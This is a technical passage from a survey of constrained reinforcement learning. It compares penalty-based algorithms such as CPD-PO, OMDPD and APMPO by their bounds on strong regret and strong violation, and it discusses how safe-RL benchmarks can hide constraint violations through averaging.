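In the two-action example, the ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 1 gives every policy a score of 0.5. The always-risky policy gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, while the always-safe policy gets no reward and a bonus of 0.5, so the learner loses nothing by alternating between them. With an exact penalty of weight 2, the always-risky policy scores 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, as does the always-safe policy. The alternating learner therefore averages 0 per episode, while the coin flip still scores 0.5.

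### How large the weight has to be

A policy that takes the risky action with probability p scores p − w·max(0, p − 0.5). The score rises with p at rate 1 below the threshold of 0.5 and changes at rate 1 − w above it. With w = 0.5, the always-risky policy is best, with a score of 0.75. With w = 1, every p from 0.5 to 1 ties. The coin flip (p = 0.5) is the single best policy only when w is greater than 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this problem.

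The same holds in general. Recall that R(π) is at most R_opt + λ_opt·g(π), where g(π) is the policy's gap. Subtracting the penalty gives

R(π) − w·max(0, g(π)) ≤ R_opt − (w − λ_opt)·max(0, g(π)).

If w is greater than λ_opt, every unsafe policy scores below R_opt, while the best permitted policy scores exactly R_opt. The penalised problem then has the same solutions as the constrained one, which is why the penalty is called exact. A quadratic penalty of (β/2)·max(0, g(π))² is not exact. In the example, for β of at least 2, it makes the best choice p = 0.5 + 1/β, which is unsafe for every finite β.

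The penalty weight w only has to exceed the correct Lagrange multiplier, not equal it. At λ = 2, the always-safe policy is best under the ordinary Lagrangian, whereas the coin flip is best under the exact penalty at both w = 2 and w = 20.

The inequality also removes cancellation. Let s_k be the amount by which the penalised score of π_k falls short of R_opt. With w above λ_opt, s_k is at least (w − λ_opt)·max(0, g_k), so it is never negative and no episode can offset another. If all the shortfalls add up to at most B, then

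V⁺(K) ≤ B/(w − λ_opt) and Reg⁺(K) ≤ B.

The second bound holds because adding a penalty can only increase an episode's shortfall. A learner that keeps its total penalised shortfall small therefore gets both strong guarantees.

The penalty has to apply to the expected cost. Suppose a designer instead penalises the realised cost of each episode. A risky episode has a cost of 1, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so a policy that takes the risky action with probability p receives an average penalty of 0.5·w·p and scores p(1 − w/2). If the weight w is above 2, the best policy never takes the risky action, even though the constraint permits it half the time.

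### CPD-PO and its two prices

Backward induction can't maximise P(π) directly, because the penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost and does not split into separate charges for each step. But for any given policy, P(π) equals the ordinary Lagrangian with a price of w if the policy is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* builds an algorithm on this idea, called CPD-PO (constrained primal-dual policy optimization). With one constraint, each episode goes as follows:

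1. The learner plays π_k and updates its averages and margins of error.
2. It calculates the expected cost of π_k in the average transition model, using optimistic costs.
3. It sets λ_k to (H + 1)/ρ if this estimate exceeds the threshold, and to 0 otherwise.
4. It gives a policy-learning subroutine the optimistic reward minus λ_k times the optimistic cost for each state and action it visited, and the subroutine updates the policy.

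With several constraints, each has its own price. None of the steps requires a linear program.

The standard proof fails to bound the strong violation because gradient steps can't track a Lagrange multiplier that equals λ_max in unsafe episodes and zero in all others. CPD-PO uses these values, apart from estimation errors, because it chooses each multiplier after the policy is known.

The policy update is now the difficult part, because the rewards jump whenever the Lagrange multiplier does. In the two-action example, the multiplier is either 0 or 4. If the learner used backward induction, it would take the risky action after a multiplier of 0 and the safe action after a multiplier of 4, alternating forever. CPD-PO instead uses PO-DB, a method that Luo, Wei and Lee published in 2021 for problems with adversarial losses, which may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. PO-DB changes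 the policy in small steps, state by state, and adds a bonus for exploration. Its total loss exceeds that of any fixed policy by at most order √K, whatever the sequence of losses.

Small steps matter a lot in the example. Suppose the learner knows the costs and uses the exponential-weights update with η = 1/√K as a stand-in for PO-DB. The log-odds of the risky action rise by η after a safe episode and fall by 3η after an unsafe one. Starting from equal probabilities, they cycle through 0, η, −2η and −η. One episode in four is unsafe, and its gap is only about η/4.

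The table compares this learner's approximate strong violation with that of the standard primal-dual learner, which circles the optimum. The last column uses CPD-PO's margins for a failure probability of 10%.

| Episodes K | Standard loop, costs known | Two prices, costs known | Two prices, costs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 6 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 141,000 | 63 | 23,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 14,100,000 | 625 | 260,000 |

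When the costs are unknown, the exact penalty removes the oscillations but some violation remains, almost all of it from optimism. The penalty is zero as long as the optimistic cost estimate is within the threshold, so the learner's true cost stays slightly above the threshold, much as it does with OptCMDP.

### Why both strong bounds follow

The central lemma of the CPD-PO analysis is the penalty inequality with w = (H + 1)/ρ. Since λ_opt is at most H/ρ, w exceeds λ_opt by at least 1/ρ, so any policy's return minus w times its violation is at most R_opt.

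Let D_k be the amount by which the best permitted policy outscores π_k at the price λ_k. PO-DB's guarantee bounds the sum of the D_k by order √K, after a correction for the optimistic estimates. The best permitted policy never pays a penalty and may even receive credit for slack, so it scores at least R_opt. The policy π_k pays w·max(0, g_k), apart from an estimation error e_k. Together with the lemma, this gives

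D_k ≥ max(0, g_k)/ρ − e_k.

The errors e_k also add up to order √K, because they shrink for the states and actions that the learner visits. Summing over all episodes bounds V⁺(K)/ρ by order √K. Both sums on the other side of the inequality contain a factor 1/ρ, so multiplying by ρ removes the Slater gap from the bound on violation.

For regret, the inequality shows that D_k + e_k is never negative. The reward shortfall in episode k is also at most D_k + e_k, because the learner incurs a penalty only if its policy looks unsafe. The positive parts of the shortfalls therefore also sum to order √K, but this bound still has the factor 1/ρ.

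With S states, A actions, H steps, m constraints and a Slater gap of ρ, the bound on strong violation over K episodes is Õ(mSH⁴√(AK) + mH⁵), and the bound on strong regret is larger by a factor of 1/ρ. For the toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, one constraint and a Slater gap of 1, both bounds are about 200,000√K, ignoring logarithms. They fall below the trivial bound HK after about 400 million episodes. OptCMDP needs only about 105,000, so avoiding the linear program makes the guarantee much weaker at practical run lengths. The regularised methods need more than 10^25 episodes.

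Zuo and colleagues list CPD-PO as working without a known safe policy. It does, but it takes the Slater gap ρ as an input, and overestimating ρ can make the penalty too weak to prevent violations. Suppose the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.45, the risky one has reward 1 and cost 0.55, and the threshold is 0.5. The Slater gap is then 0.05, and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 10. If the designer believes the gap is 0.25 and therefore sets the penalty weight to 8, the learner settles on the risky action and exceeds the threshold by 0.05 in every later episode.

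CPD-PO has no last-iterate guarantee. The penalty weight keeps switching between its two values, and the proof does not rule out a bad policy in the final episode. The preprint reports no simulations, so there is little evidence of how the method behaves in runs much shorter than the bounds require.

### When the Slater gap is unknown

A designer who doesn't know ρ could simply choose a very large weight. Whatever the weight, a policy that maximises the penalised score exceeds the threshold by at most H/w, because a larger excess would cost more than all the reward on offer. But a larger weight also makes the policy learner's losses larger, and its error grows in proportion. If that error is at most c(1 + w)√K, then

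Reg(K) + w·V⁺(K) ≤ c(1 + w)√K.

The regret can't be lower than −HK, so the strong violation is at most HK/w + c(1 + 1/w)√K. Setting w = K^(1/4) bounds both regret and strong violation by order K^(3/4). For a million episodes, K^(3/4) is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √K.

A better solution comes from online convex optimisation, the field in which Yuan and Lamperski studied squared violations. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang introduced long-term constraints to this field in 2012, also to avoid slow projections. They allowed violations in individual rounds as long as the signed total stayed small, and over T rounds they obtained regret of order √T and total signed violation of order T^(3/4).

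Guo and co-authors (2022) counted only positive violations and obtained the same two rates for constraints that change arbitrarily. Sinha and Vaze (2024) then reduced the violation to order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, by using a weight that grows exponentially with the violation so far.

To see why the exponential helps, let W_k be the strong violation after k episodes, and define the potential

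Φ(W) = e^(βW) − 1.

In episode k the learner uses the slope Φ′(W_k) = β·e^(βW_k) as its penalty weight. Because Φ curves upwards, it grows in episode k by at most Φ′(W_k)·max(0, g_k), which is exactly the penalty that the learner pays. A comparison policy that is safe in every episode pays nothing. Adding up all the episodes therefore gives

Φ(W_K) + Reg(K) ≤ c√K·(1 + Φ′(W_K)),

where the right-hand side is the policy learner's error, which scales with the largest weight it has faced. Setting β = 1/(2c√K) turns the term with Φ′ into half of Φ(W_K) + 1, so

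Φ(W_K)/2 + Reg(K) ≤ c√K + 1/2.

The potential is never negative, so regret is at most of order √K. Since regret is at least −HK, the potential is at most about 2HK, which limits the strong violation W_K to about 2c√K·log(2HK). With c = 1 and H = 1, the strong violation over a million episodes is at most about 29,000.

In effect, the learner may let the potential grow in proportion to K, but an exponential potential of that size corresponds to a violation of only √K times a logarithm. With a quadratic potential, the same argument gives a weaker violation bound of K^(3/4) if regret is to stay at √K.

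The weight in this scheme never falls. Under an exact penalty, the best policy is the same for all weights above λ_opt, so an excessive weight affects only how large the policy learner's errors can be. In an ordinary primal-dual method, never lowering the weight would be a serious flaw, because a weight stuck above its correct value makes the learner permanently overcautious.

The learner runs more unsafe episodes because it doesn't know ρ. In the two-action example with a million episodes and c = 1, the weight starts at 0.0005 and passes 1 only when the strong violation reaches about 15,200. Until then, the always-risky policy has the best penalised score. Each unsafe episode adds 0.5 to the strong violation, so this takes about 30,000 unsafe episodes, or 3% of the run, all of them at the start. CPD-PO applies the full weight from the first episode that looks unsafe.

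### OMDPD and costs that change

Zhu and colleagues bring the exponential weight to CMDPs with OMDPD (optimistic mirror descent primal-dual). Its running total only ever increases:

λ_k = λ_{k−1} + a·max(0, estimated gap of π_k),

where a is a scaling constant and Φ′(λ_k) is the penalty weight. The policy update has two phases, one that predicts the next policy from the latest gradient and one that refines it. Strong violation and signed regret are both Õ(√K), and the Slater gap may be zero.

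This works without a Slater gap, even though the correct penalty weight can then be arbitrarily high, because a very high correct weight means that a small violation gains a lot of reward. A learner whose weight is too low therefore accumulates limited violation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the safe action has a cost of exactly 0.5, and the risky action has a cost of 0.501 and earns 1 more reward. No policy has any slack, and the correct weight is 1,000. A learner that always takes the risky action exceeds the threshold by only 0.001 per episode, which adds up to 1,000, or √K, over K = 1,000,000 episodes.

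The guarantee also covers adversarial costs, but the learner then needs much more feedback. After each episode, it has to see that episode's cost for every action in every state at every step, including those it never visited. A car on the ramp, for example, would have to learn the cost on that trip of each manoeuvre it didn't try. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, the learner only needs to see the costs along its own path. For rewards, this limited feedback is enough in both cases.

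OMDPD is computationally heavy because each phase of its update optimises over how often the learner visits each state and action, for all plausible transition models. This kind of problem also makes OptCMDP slow. Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, simplify the computation by translating the CMDP into Sinha and Vaze's convex problem. Their algorithm needs only one projection per episode and also achieves √K regret and strong violation when losses and constraints are adversarial.

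Zhu and colleagues also argue that estimation prevents better bounds. If the reward function is fixed and a perfect simulator provides accurate estimates of the rewards and transitions, OMDPD's regret stays below a constant, even when the costs are unknown and adversarial.

The OMDPD paper's comparison table is misleading about earlier work. It lists Efroni and colleagues as having √K violation only under the weaker measure and as requiring a Slater gap. This is true of their two methods that use Lagrange multipliers, but not of their linear-programming methods, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus. Müller and colleagues and the CPD-PO paper both credit the latter two with √K bounds under the stronger measure. OMDPD's rates were therefore not new for costs with a fixed distribution. Its advance is in handling adversarial costs, which OptCMDP cannot do.

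Because of the lower bound that Stradi and colleagues proved, √K is also a natural limit for methods whose guarantees ignore the Slater gap.

### Safe on average or safe in every episode

When costs change, the choice of comparison policy determines whether learning is possible. One natural choice is the best fixed policy whose average cost over the whole run is within the threshold. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear under this choice, even if negative violations can cancel positive ones.

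A variant of the two-action example shows the problem. The rewards and the threshold of 0.5 stay the same for 1,000 episodes, and the risky action costs 1 in the first 500. After that, one of two things happens:

- In case A, the risky action becomes free.
- In case B, both actions cost exactly 0.5.

In case A, always taking the risky action earns the maximum reward of 1,000. Its total cost is 500, or 0.5 per episode, so it is safe on average. A learner with low regret must therefore take the risky action in nearly all of the first 500 episodes. In case B, the same choices produce a signed violation of about 250, which the learner can never reduce because neither action has any slack afterwards. No learner can tell the two cases apart before episode 501, so every learner does badly in at least one of them. The loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K.

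Zhu et al. and Yu et al. avoid this result by comparing the learner only with policies that are safe in every episode. The first 500 episodes limit such a policy to taking the risky action with probability at most 0.5, and it earns 500 in either case. A learner that takes the risky action with probability 0.5 in every episode earns the same without any violation, so it does not need to gamble on case A.

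The drawback is that one unusual episode can lower the standard for the whole run. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the risky action has a cost of 0.5 in every episode except one, where its cost is 1. A policy that is safe on average can take the risky action almost every time, but one that is safe in every episode can take it only half the time. A learner with zero regret against the stricter policy may then earn only about half the reward available in the other episodes. Strict comparison is therefore reasonable if the costs vary moderately around a typical value, but much less informative about performance if they include rare extremes.

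*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana et al., 2026) responds to this impossibility with guarantees for bandits that weaken gradually as the constraints become less stable. If the learner sees only the costs of the actions it takes, positive violation over K rounds is Õ(√K + D) and regret is Õ(√K + D√K), where D measures how much the constraints vary. For a million rounds and D = 100, ignoring constants, the violation bound is 1,100 and the regret bound is 101,000, so even modest instability mostly hurts the reward.

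According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, when losses and constraints are fully adversarial, the best existing methods keep violation sublinear and compete with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward, where ρ is the Slater gap. If ρ is 0.5, the fraction is one third. A learner can therefore compete with either a weaker set of policies or a fraction of the optimal reward from a stronger set.

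### Methods for large state spaces

OMDPD and the algorithm of Roy and Das work with finite tables of states. Yu and colleagues extend the exponential weight to linear CMDPs. For strong violation, their running total changes by

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + max(0, Ĉ_k − α) − r_k,

where Ĉ_k is the estimated cost and r_k is a small deduction that adapts to the size of past prices. The price is Φ′(Z_k), and the learner charges it only if the policy just played appears to break the constraint. This combines the on-off price of CPD-PO with a level that the learner works out from its own violations, so ρ is not an input.

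The deduction r_k solves a problem that had limited an earlier paper from the same group to a rate of K^(3/4) for adversarial losses. To stop the dual variable from growing too large, the earlier algorithm repeatedly mixed a small amount of uniformly random behaviour into the policy. In a linear CMDP, this mixing makes the set of possible policies much more complicated, so the learner has to use wider margins of error. The deduction keeps the dual variable stable without mixing. Yu and colleagues adapted it from their own 2026 result in convex optimisation.

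An exponential penalty weight creates a similar difficulty, because very large weights would also widen the margins. The algorithm therefore caps the weight at K^8, and the proof for the signed version shows that, with high probability, the weight never reaches this cap.

With d features, regret and strong violation are both Õ(√(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 4,200√K + 10 million for 10 features and 10 steps, which falls below HK after about 1.5 million episodes. If the costs are adversarial, the algorithm needs the full cost function after every episode, as OMDPD does, and here the same applies to the losses. Yu and colleagues call learning from the visited states and actions alone an open problem. For costs with a fixed distribution, they say a few modifications make such limited cost feedback sufficient.

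Peng and co-authors presented APMPO at ICML in 2026. It is for linear CMDPs with fixed reward and cost distributions and, unlike Yu and colleagues' algorithm, it bounds strong regret as well as strong violation. According to Yu and colleagues, both bounds are Õ(√K) with a Slater gap and Õ(K^(3/4)) without one. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, this limits the number of episodes that violate the constraint by at least 0.1 to about 10,000 with a Slater gap and 316,000 without one.

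| Method | Strong violation | Slater gap | Adversarial costs | Computation independent of the number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD-PO | √K | Must be positive and known | No | No |
| OMDPD | √K | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Roy and Das | √K | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Yu and colleagues, extended algorithm | √K | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| APMPO | √K with a gap, K^(3/4) without | Improves the rate | No | Yes |

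The summary of *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* calls APMPO's guarantees without a Slater gap the first sublinear ones of their kind. Ghosh and colleagues had already achieved √K bounds on regret and strong violation in linear CMDPs without such a gap, by searching for a suitable Lagrange multiplier in every episode. But their regret lets negative terms cancel positive ones, and Yu and colleagues describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient, so the claim can hold only for strong regret or for efficient methods. The difference between the two kinds of regret matters most without a Slater gap, because a small violation can then earn enough extra reward to offset a large loss in other episodes.

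## Which measure fits which safety requirement

A strong bound usually has a drawback, such as slower learning or the need to know the Slater gap. Whether the bound is worth that drawback depends on the kind of harm the constraint is meant to limit.

### From the harm to the measure

The signed sum fits a budget in which the learner can save what it doesn't use and repay what it overuses. Stradi and colleagues mention agents that bid in advertising auctions and must not use up their budget. If such an agent overspends on Monday and underspends by the same amount on Tuesday, the advertiser has lost nothing. But the account has to cover the overspending in the meantime, so the running total must never exceed the reserve. The alternating learner needs a reserve of only 0.5, while a learner whose signed violation can reach √K needs 1,000 over a million episodes. The signed sum doesn't fit a drone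 that recharges fully between flights, because it can't carry unused energy over to the next flight, so a cautious flight doesn't make up for one that drains the battery.

Wear on equipment is permanent and adds up. If an overload shortens the life of a transformer's insulation, a light load the next day doesn't restore it. The strong violation measures this wear well if loads below the limit do no damage and damage above it grows in proportion to the excess. If ordinary loads also wear the transformer out, total cost is the better measure. If damage grows faster than the excess, the sum of squared gaps may be better.

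The case for ignoring slack depends on there being a real threshold. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym tasks, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue that safety requirements generally have one, and that lowering the cost below it no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

In some tasks, a violation causes harm only if it is large, as may be the case in the anaesthesia example from Zuo and colleagues. The designer should then limit the largest violation or, if all violations above some size ε do about the same damage, count those violations.

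Avoiding a collision does not "repair" an earlier crash, as Stradi and colleagues put it. If even one unsafe episode is unacceptable, a slowly growing strong violation is not enough, and every episode must have zero violation. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) contrast driving with nuclear reactor control in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited, so a car's designer may only be able to minimise unsafe behaviour, while a reactor leaves no margin for error. Even zero violation in expected cost is too weak for the reactor, which needs a limit on the cost that actually occurs in each episode or at each step.

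If a company trains a robot in a simulator and ships only the final policy, violations during training harm nobody. The company then needs a last-iterate guarantee, although a strong bound also helps if it is willing to ship a policy drawn at random from the run. For this reason, Müller and colleagues argue for strong violation when there is no simulator. The last-iterate guarantee covers only the simulated environment, so if an episode's expected cost can be 0.05 higher in reality, the company needs a safety margin of at least 0.05.

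### Expected risk and realised harm

The strong violation depends on expected costs, so it can differ between learners that do the same amount of harm. For example, it is 0 for the coin-flip learner and 250 for the alternating learner.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They argue that equal total costs typically mean equal amounts of risk, so a measure should include all costs, not only those above the threshold. They also like that the cost rate is simple to interpret, since multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which one can compare with the threshold. But that comparison is equivalent to testing whether the signed violation, computed from realised costs, is at most zero. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with large swings can have the same cost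 rate as a steady run, even though the run with large swings is clearly less desirable.

The objection is strongest when harm is rare. Suppose a trip has a cost of 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and the limit on expected cost is 0.001. One learner has a crash risk of 0.001 on every trip, while another's risk alternates between 0.002 and 0. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of crashes is one for each learner, and each has about a 37% chance of having none. Yet the first learner has a strong violation of 0, and the second has a strong violation of 0.5.

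One reply is that each trip may have a different passenger, and the safety of some passengers does not compensate the others. This reply is weaker if passengers board at random, because each passenger then has the same 0.001 risk before learning which trip they are on.

Real learners, however, tend to violate the constraint for many episodes in a row before they swing back. In the two-action example with 10,000 episodes, the standard primal-dual learner stays above the threshold for about 710 consecutive episodes. For a fleet that makes 100 trips a day, this is about a week. The fleet takes the risky action 78% of the time on average in that week and 22% in the next. Someone who rides only in the first week, or who lives along a route the fleet uses only in that week, bears far more risk than the constraint allows.

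Another reply applies to long episodes, where the realised cost may be close to its expectation. Suppose an episode consists of many independent choices between the two actions, and the threshold is half the number of choices. One learner flips a coin at each choice, and the other alternates between entirely risky and entirely safe episodes. The table shows how far each learner's realised cost exceeds the threshold, averaged over all episodes, with episodes below the threshold counted as zero.

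| Choices per episode | Threshold | Coin flips | Alternating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 2,500 |

With one choice per episode, the realised excess is the same for both learners, so the objection is correct. With 100 choices, the excess is already more than 12 times as large for the alternating learner, and the strong violation is roughly accurate. This holds only when the cost is a sum of many small, nearly independent parts. It doesn't hold for crashes, because a crash is a single event and the cost of a trip is 0 or 1 however many steps the trip has.

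The strong violation therefore measures excess risk in each episode rather than damage. This makes it suitable for a passenger or a regulator with a risk limit. The total cost would be more useful to an insurer that pays for every crash.

### What a strong bound still allows

A sublinear bound allows large violations early on. The number allowed depends on whether the bound holds only at the end of the run or after every episode. Suppose the largest possible violation in one episode is 0.5. If the strong violation is at most 10√K for a planned run of K = 1,000,000 episodes, the first 20,000 episodes can all violate the constraint by 0.5. If the strong violation is at most 10√k after every episode k, the learner can begin with at most 400 such episodes.

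If a bound holds after every episode, the number of episodes it takes to fall below HK is also the longest initial run of worst-case episodes it permits. For OptCMDP, this is about 105,000 episodes in the toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Its theorem doesn't rule out such a run, though this doesn't mean OptCMDP would behave that badly. Any early violations would affect the system's first users, so a designer may want to restrict early use to places where an unsafe episode does little damage.

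Even a bound that doesn't grow with K can have a constant too large to be useful, as FlexDOME's does. Dividing the constant by the largest possible gap gives the number of worst-case episodes that the bound permits.

Many small gaps and a few large ones can give the same sum, so the designer can also count the episodes whose gap exceeds one or two chosen sizes. This count requires no new data.

### Keeping every episode safe

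Learners that must satisfy the constraint in every episode usually start from a known strictly safe policy, π_safe. They must play it often enough to collect the data needed to show that other policies are safe. But if they play it in a fixed share of episodes, regret grows in proportion to K unless π_safe is optimal.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) proposes playing π_safe only while the learner is unsure how safe that policy is. Let ξ be the amount by which π_safe's cost is below the threshold. In the one-step version of the method, the learner plays π_safe whenever the margin of error on its cost exceeds ξ/2. Otherwise, the learner chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the threshold.

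Each time the learner plays π_safe, the margin of error for that policy shrinks, so the number of such episodes grows only like log K. Once the margin is at most ξ/2, even the pessimistic estimate shows π_safe to be safe. The learner can then mix in other policies, in a share that grows as the estimates improve.

Suppose the safe action has a cost of 0, the risky one has a cost of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.4. The best permitted policy takes the risky action half the time. With a margin of error of 0.2, the pessimistic estimate of the risky action's cost is 1, so the learner takes it at most 40% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the limit rises to 47%. Unlike OptCMDP, this learner stays within the threshold as it approaches the best policy.

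The full method works in linear CMDPs, where the number of states can be very large. The learner computes a policy from optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs, with a weight λ on the cost, and softens it as in the method of Zhou and colleagues. It first tests the policy at the largest permitted λ. If that policy's pessimistic cost is above the threshold, the learner plays π_safe. If the policy at λ = 0 passes the test, the learner plays that policy. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between the two values of λ and ends with a value that passes but is close to one that fails.

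This search takes about H steps per episode, up to logarithmic factors. Ghosh and colleagues' earlier method for linear CMDPs requires on the order of K^H computation and still allows violations.

With high probability, every episode is safe and the regret is

Õ(H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)√(d⁵K)),

where d is the number of features. The first term is the ordinary cost of exploration, the second comes from playing π_safe, and the third is the price of caution about costs. With 10 features, 10 steps and ξ = 1, the terms are about 3,200√K, 10 million and 3.2 million × √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. Caution dominates, and the bound stays above HK for the first 10^11 episodes. For small state spaces, Kitamura and colleagues list bounds for two older methods based on linear programs. In the toy problem, the one by Liu and colleagues falls below HK after about 40 million episodes, and one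 by Bura and co-authors from 2022 does so after about 4 million.

A small margin ξ makes learning harder. Halving it quadruples the term for playing π_safe, and Kitamura and colleagues cite a result showing that this dependence is unavoidable. The designer need not know ξ in advance, because the learner can estimate it by running π_safe for a while. The method handles only one constraint. It searches for a single penalty weight, which works because raising the weight makes the policy safer. Several constraints would each need their own weight, and nobody has yet shown how to search over them efficiently in this setting.

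Stradi and colleagues' method can handle several constraints in finite state spaces. In each episode, the learner chooses at random between π_safe and the policy it would otherwise play, with probabilities that satisfy every constraint even under pessimistic estimates. If a safe policy exists but isn't known, the method first searches for one with two competing learners, one choosing policies to reduce violation and the other choosing the constraint that those policies violate most. The search ends after a number of episodes that does not depend on K, and then the safe method takes over. This version requires less prior knowledge, but the designer must accept constant violation instead of zero.

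"Safe" in all these theorems still refers to expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this explicitly. Its guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, but an individual episode can still have a high cost by chance.

### Limits on what actually happens

The strictest alternative requires the realised cost of an episode to stay within the threshold with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as the almost-sure cumulative constraint. In the two-action example, this constraint permits only the safe action, so the best attainable reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

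Ray and colleagues mention milder constraints, on the probability of a high cost and on the average cost of the worst outcomes. For a policy that makes 100 coin-flip choices, the average cost is 50 over all episodes and about 59 over the worst 10%.

A designer can also keep the expected-cost constraint and lower its threshold. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) suggests lowering it by three standard deviations of the realised cost. With 100 choices, the standard deviation is at most 5, so the threshold would drop from 50 to 35 and the learner would give up 30% of the reward. If costs are normally distributed, about 0.1% of episodes would then exceed 50. Without that assumption, a general inequality guarantees only that at most 10% would. In the one-step example, the standard deviation can be 0.5, which would lower the threshold to −1, and no policy can meet that.

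*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks each action before the learner takes it, using a cost limit for the next step. The method sets this limit from the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. If the remaining budget were simply split evenly over the remaining steps, a 20-step episode with a budget of 10 would start with a limit of 0.5. If the first 5 steps used 6, the limit would drop to about 0.27.

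Per-step constraints, also called instantaneous constraints, limit each step separately, so a step below the limit can't offset one above it, even in the same episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes that every state has at least one safe action but that the learner doesn't know which actions are safe, so some violation is unavoidable. The paper measures violation by adding up the positive excess over the limit across all steps and episodes.

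*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) achieves zero violation at every step with high probability and regret that grows like √K. The result also covers non-convex sets of safe actions, which are common in collision avoidance. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but steering halfway between the two would hit it.

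Per-step limits can be too strict when only the total matters. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery. A per-step limit on energy use would forbid a steep climb even if the drone finished its flight with battery charge left.

### What benchmarks report

Averaging over several test episodes of the same policy is harmless and even necessary, because it estimates the policy's expected cost. Errors cancel when researchers average over different policies, training runs or tasks before comparing the result with the limit.

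*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used successor to Safety Gym, reports the average cost divided by the cost limit and counts values up to 1 as compliant. Suppose three training runs end with costs of 0, 5 and 65, and the limit is 25. The mean is 23.3, or 0.93 of the limit, so the result counts as compliant even though one of the three policies has a cost more than twice the limit.

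Averaging across tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, in which robots must not move too fast. Averaged over all six of these tasks, the cost of one algorithm, TRPO-Lag, is 0.98 times the limit, but on the task with a humanoid robot it is 2.38 times the limit.

Ray and colleagues prevent cancellation between runs in their measure of constraint violation by taking the positive part of each run's excess before averaging over runs and tasks. A cautious run therefore can't offset an unsafe one. But this measure describes the policy at the end of training. For training itself, they use the cost rate, which allows cancellation.

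Final results can hide much unsafe behaviour. The main tables of Tomilin and colleagues cover final policies, each tested on 128 episodes, usually with ten training runs per algorithm. An algorithm wins a task if it gets the highest reward with a cost below 25. P3O, which raises a penalty when the constraint is broken, wins most often, with 8 wins over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues also measure a scaled strong violation, which is the average positive excess during training divided by the budget. Among the four algorithms they measure this way, all at the easiest level, P3O generally has the most violation. On the task where a humanoid has to stay below a speed limit, P3O exceeds the budget of 25 by more than 25 on average. Three of the four algorithms exceed the budget on this task during training, but all four are within it at the end.

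This measure uses test results for the policies that arise during training. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during learning should account for everything the learner does, including its exploration. But single training episodes are noisy, and taking the positive part of a noisy estimate inflates the violation. In the two-action example, the coin-flip learner appears to exceed the threshold by 0.25 on average if each policy is judged by one episode. With 128 test episodes per policy, the error falls to about 0.02.

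Zhang and colleagues use the realised costs of training episodes to report the share of episodes above the limit, the average excess in those episodes and the average cost overall. The product of the first two is the average positive excess over all episodes. It shows swings that the average cost would hide, but in very short episodes it can't distinguish a risky policy from bad luck.

*CSPO* (2026) reports how often the constraint is violated and how long the learner takes to recover. It compares the average cost over each epoch (a block of training) with the limit, and starts counting after 30% of training. It would therefore count no violations for a learner that was unsafe only in the first 30% of training, or for the alternating learner if each epoch contained two episodes.

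Ji and colleagues also report the share of training each algorithm spends in different cost ranges. PPO-Lag, which uses the standard multiplier update, spends more time than CPO in both the "Strongly Unsafe" and the "Strongly Safe" range. These extremes would cancel in an average over training. With PID control of the multiplier, the learner enters the "Strongly Unsafe" range less often.

Even a benchmark that prevents cancellation needs enough training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on each of their easiest tasks to see how uncertain the final scores were. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. Ji and colleagues used just over three runs in their comparison of implementations, so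 a cost slightly below the limit in that comparison is weak evidence that an algorithm is safe.
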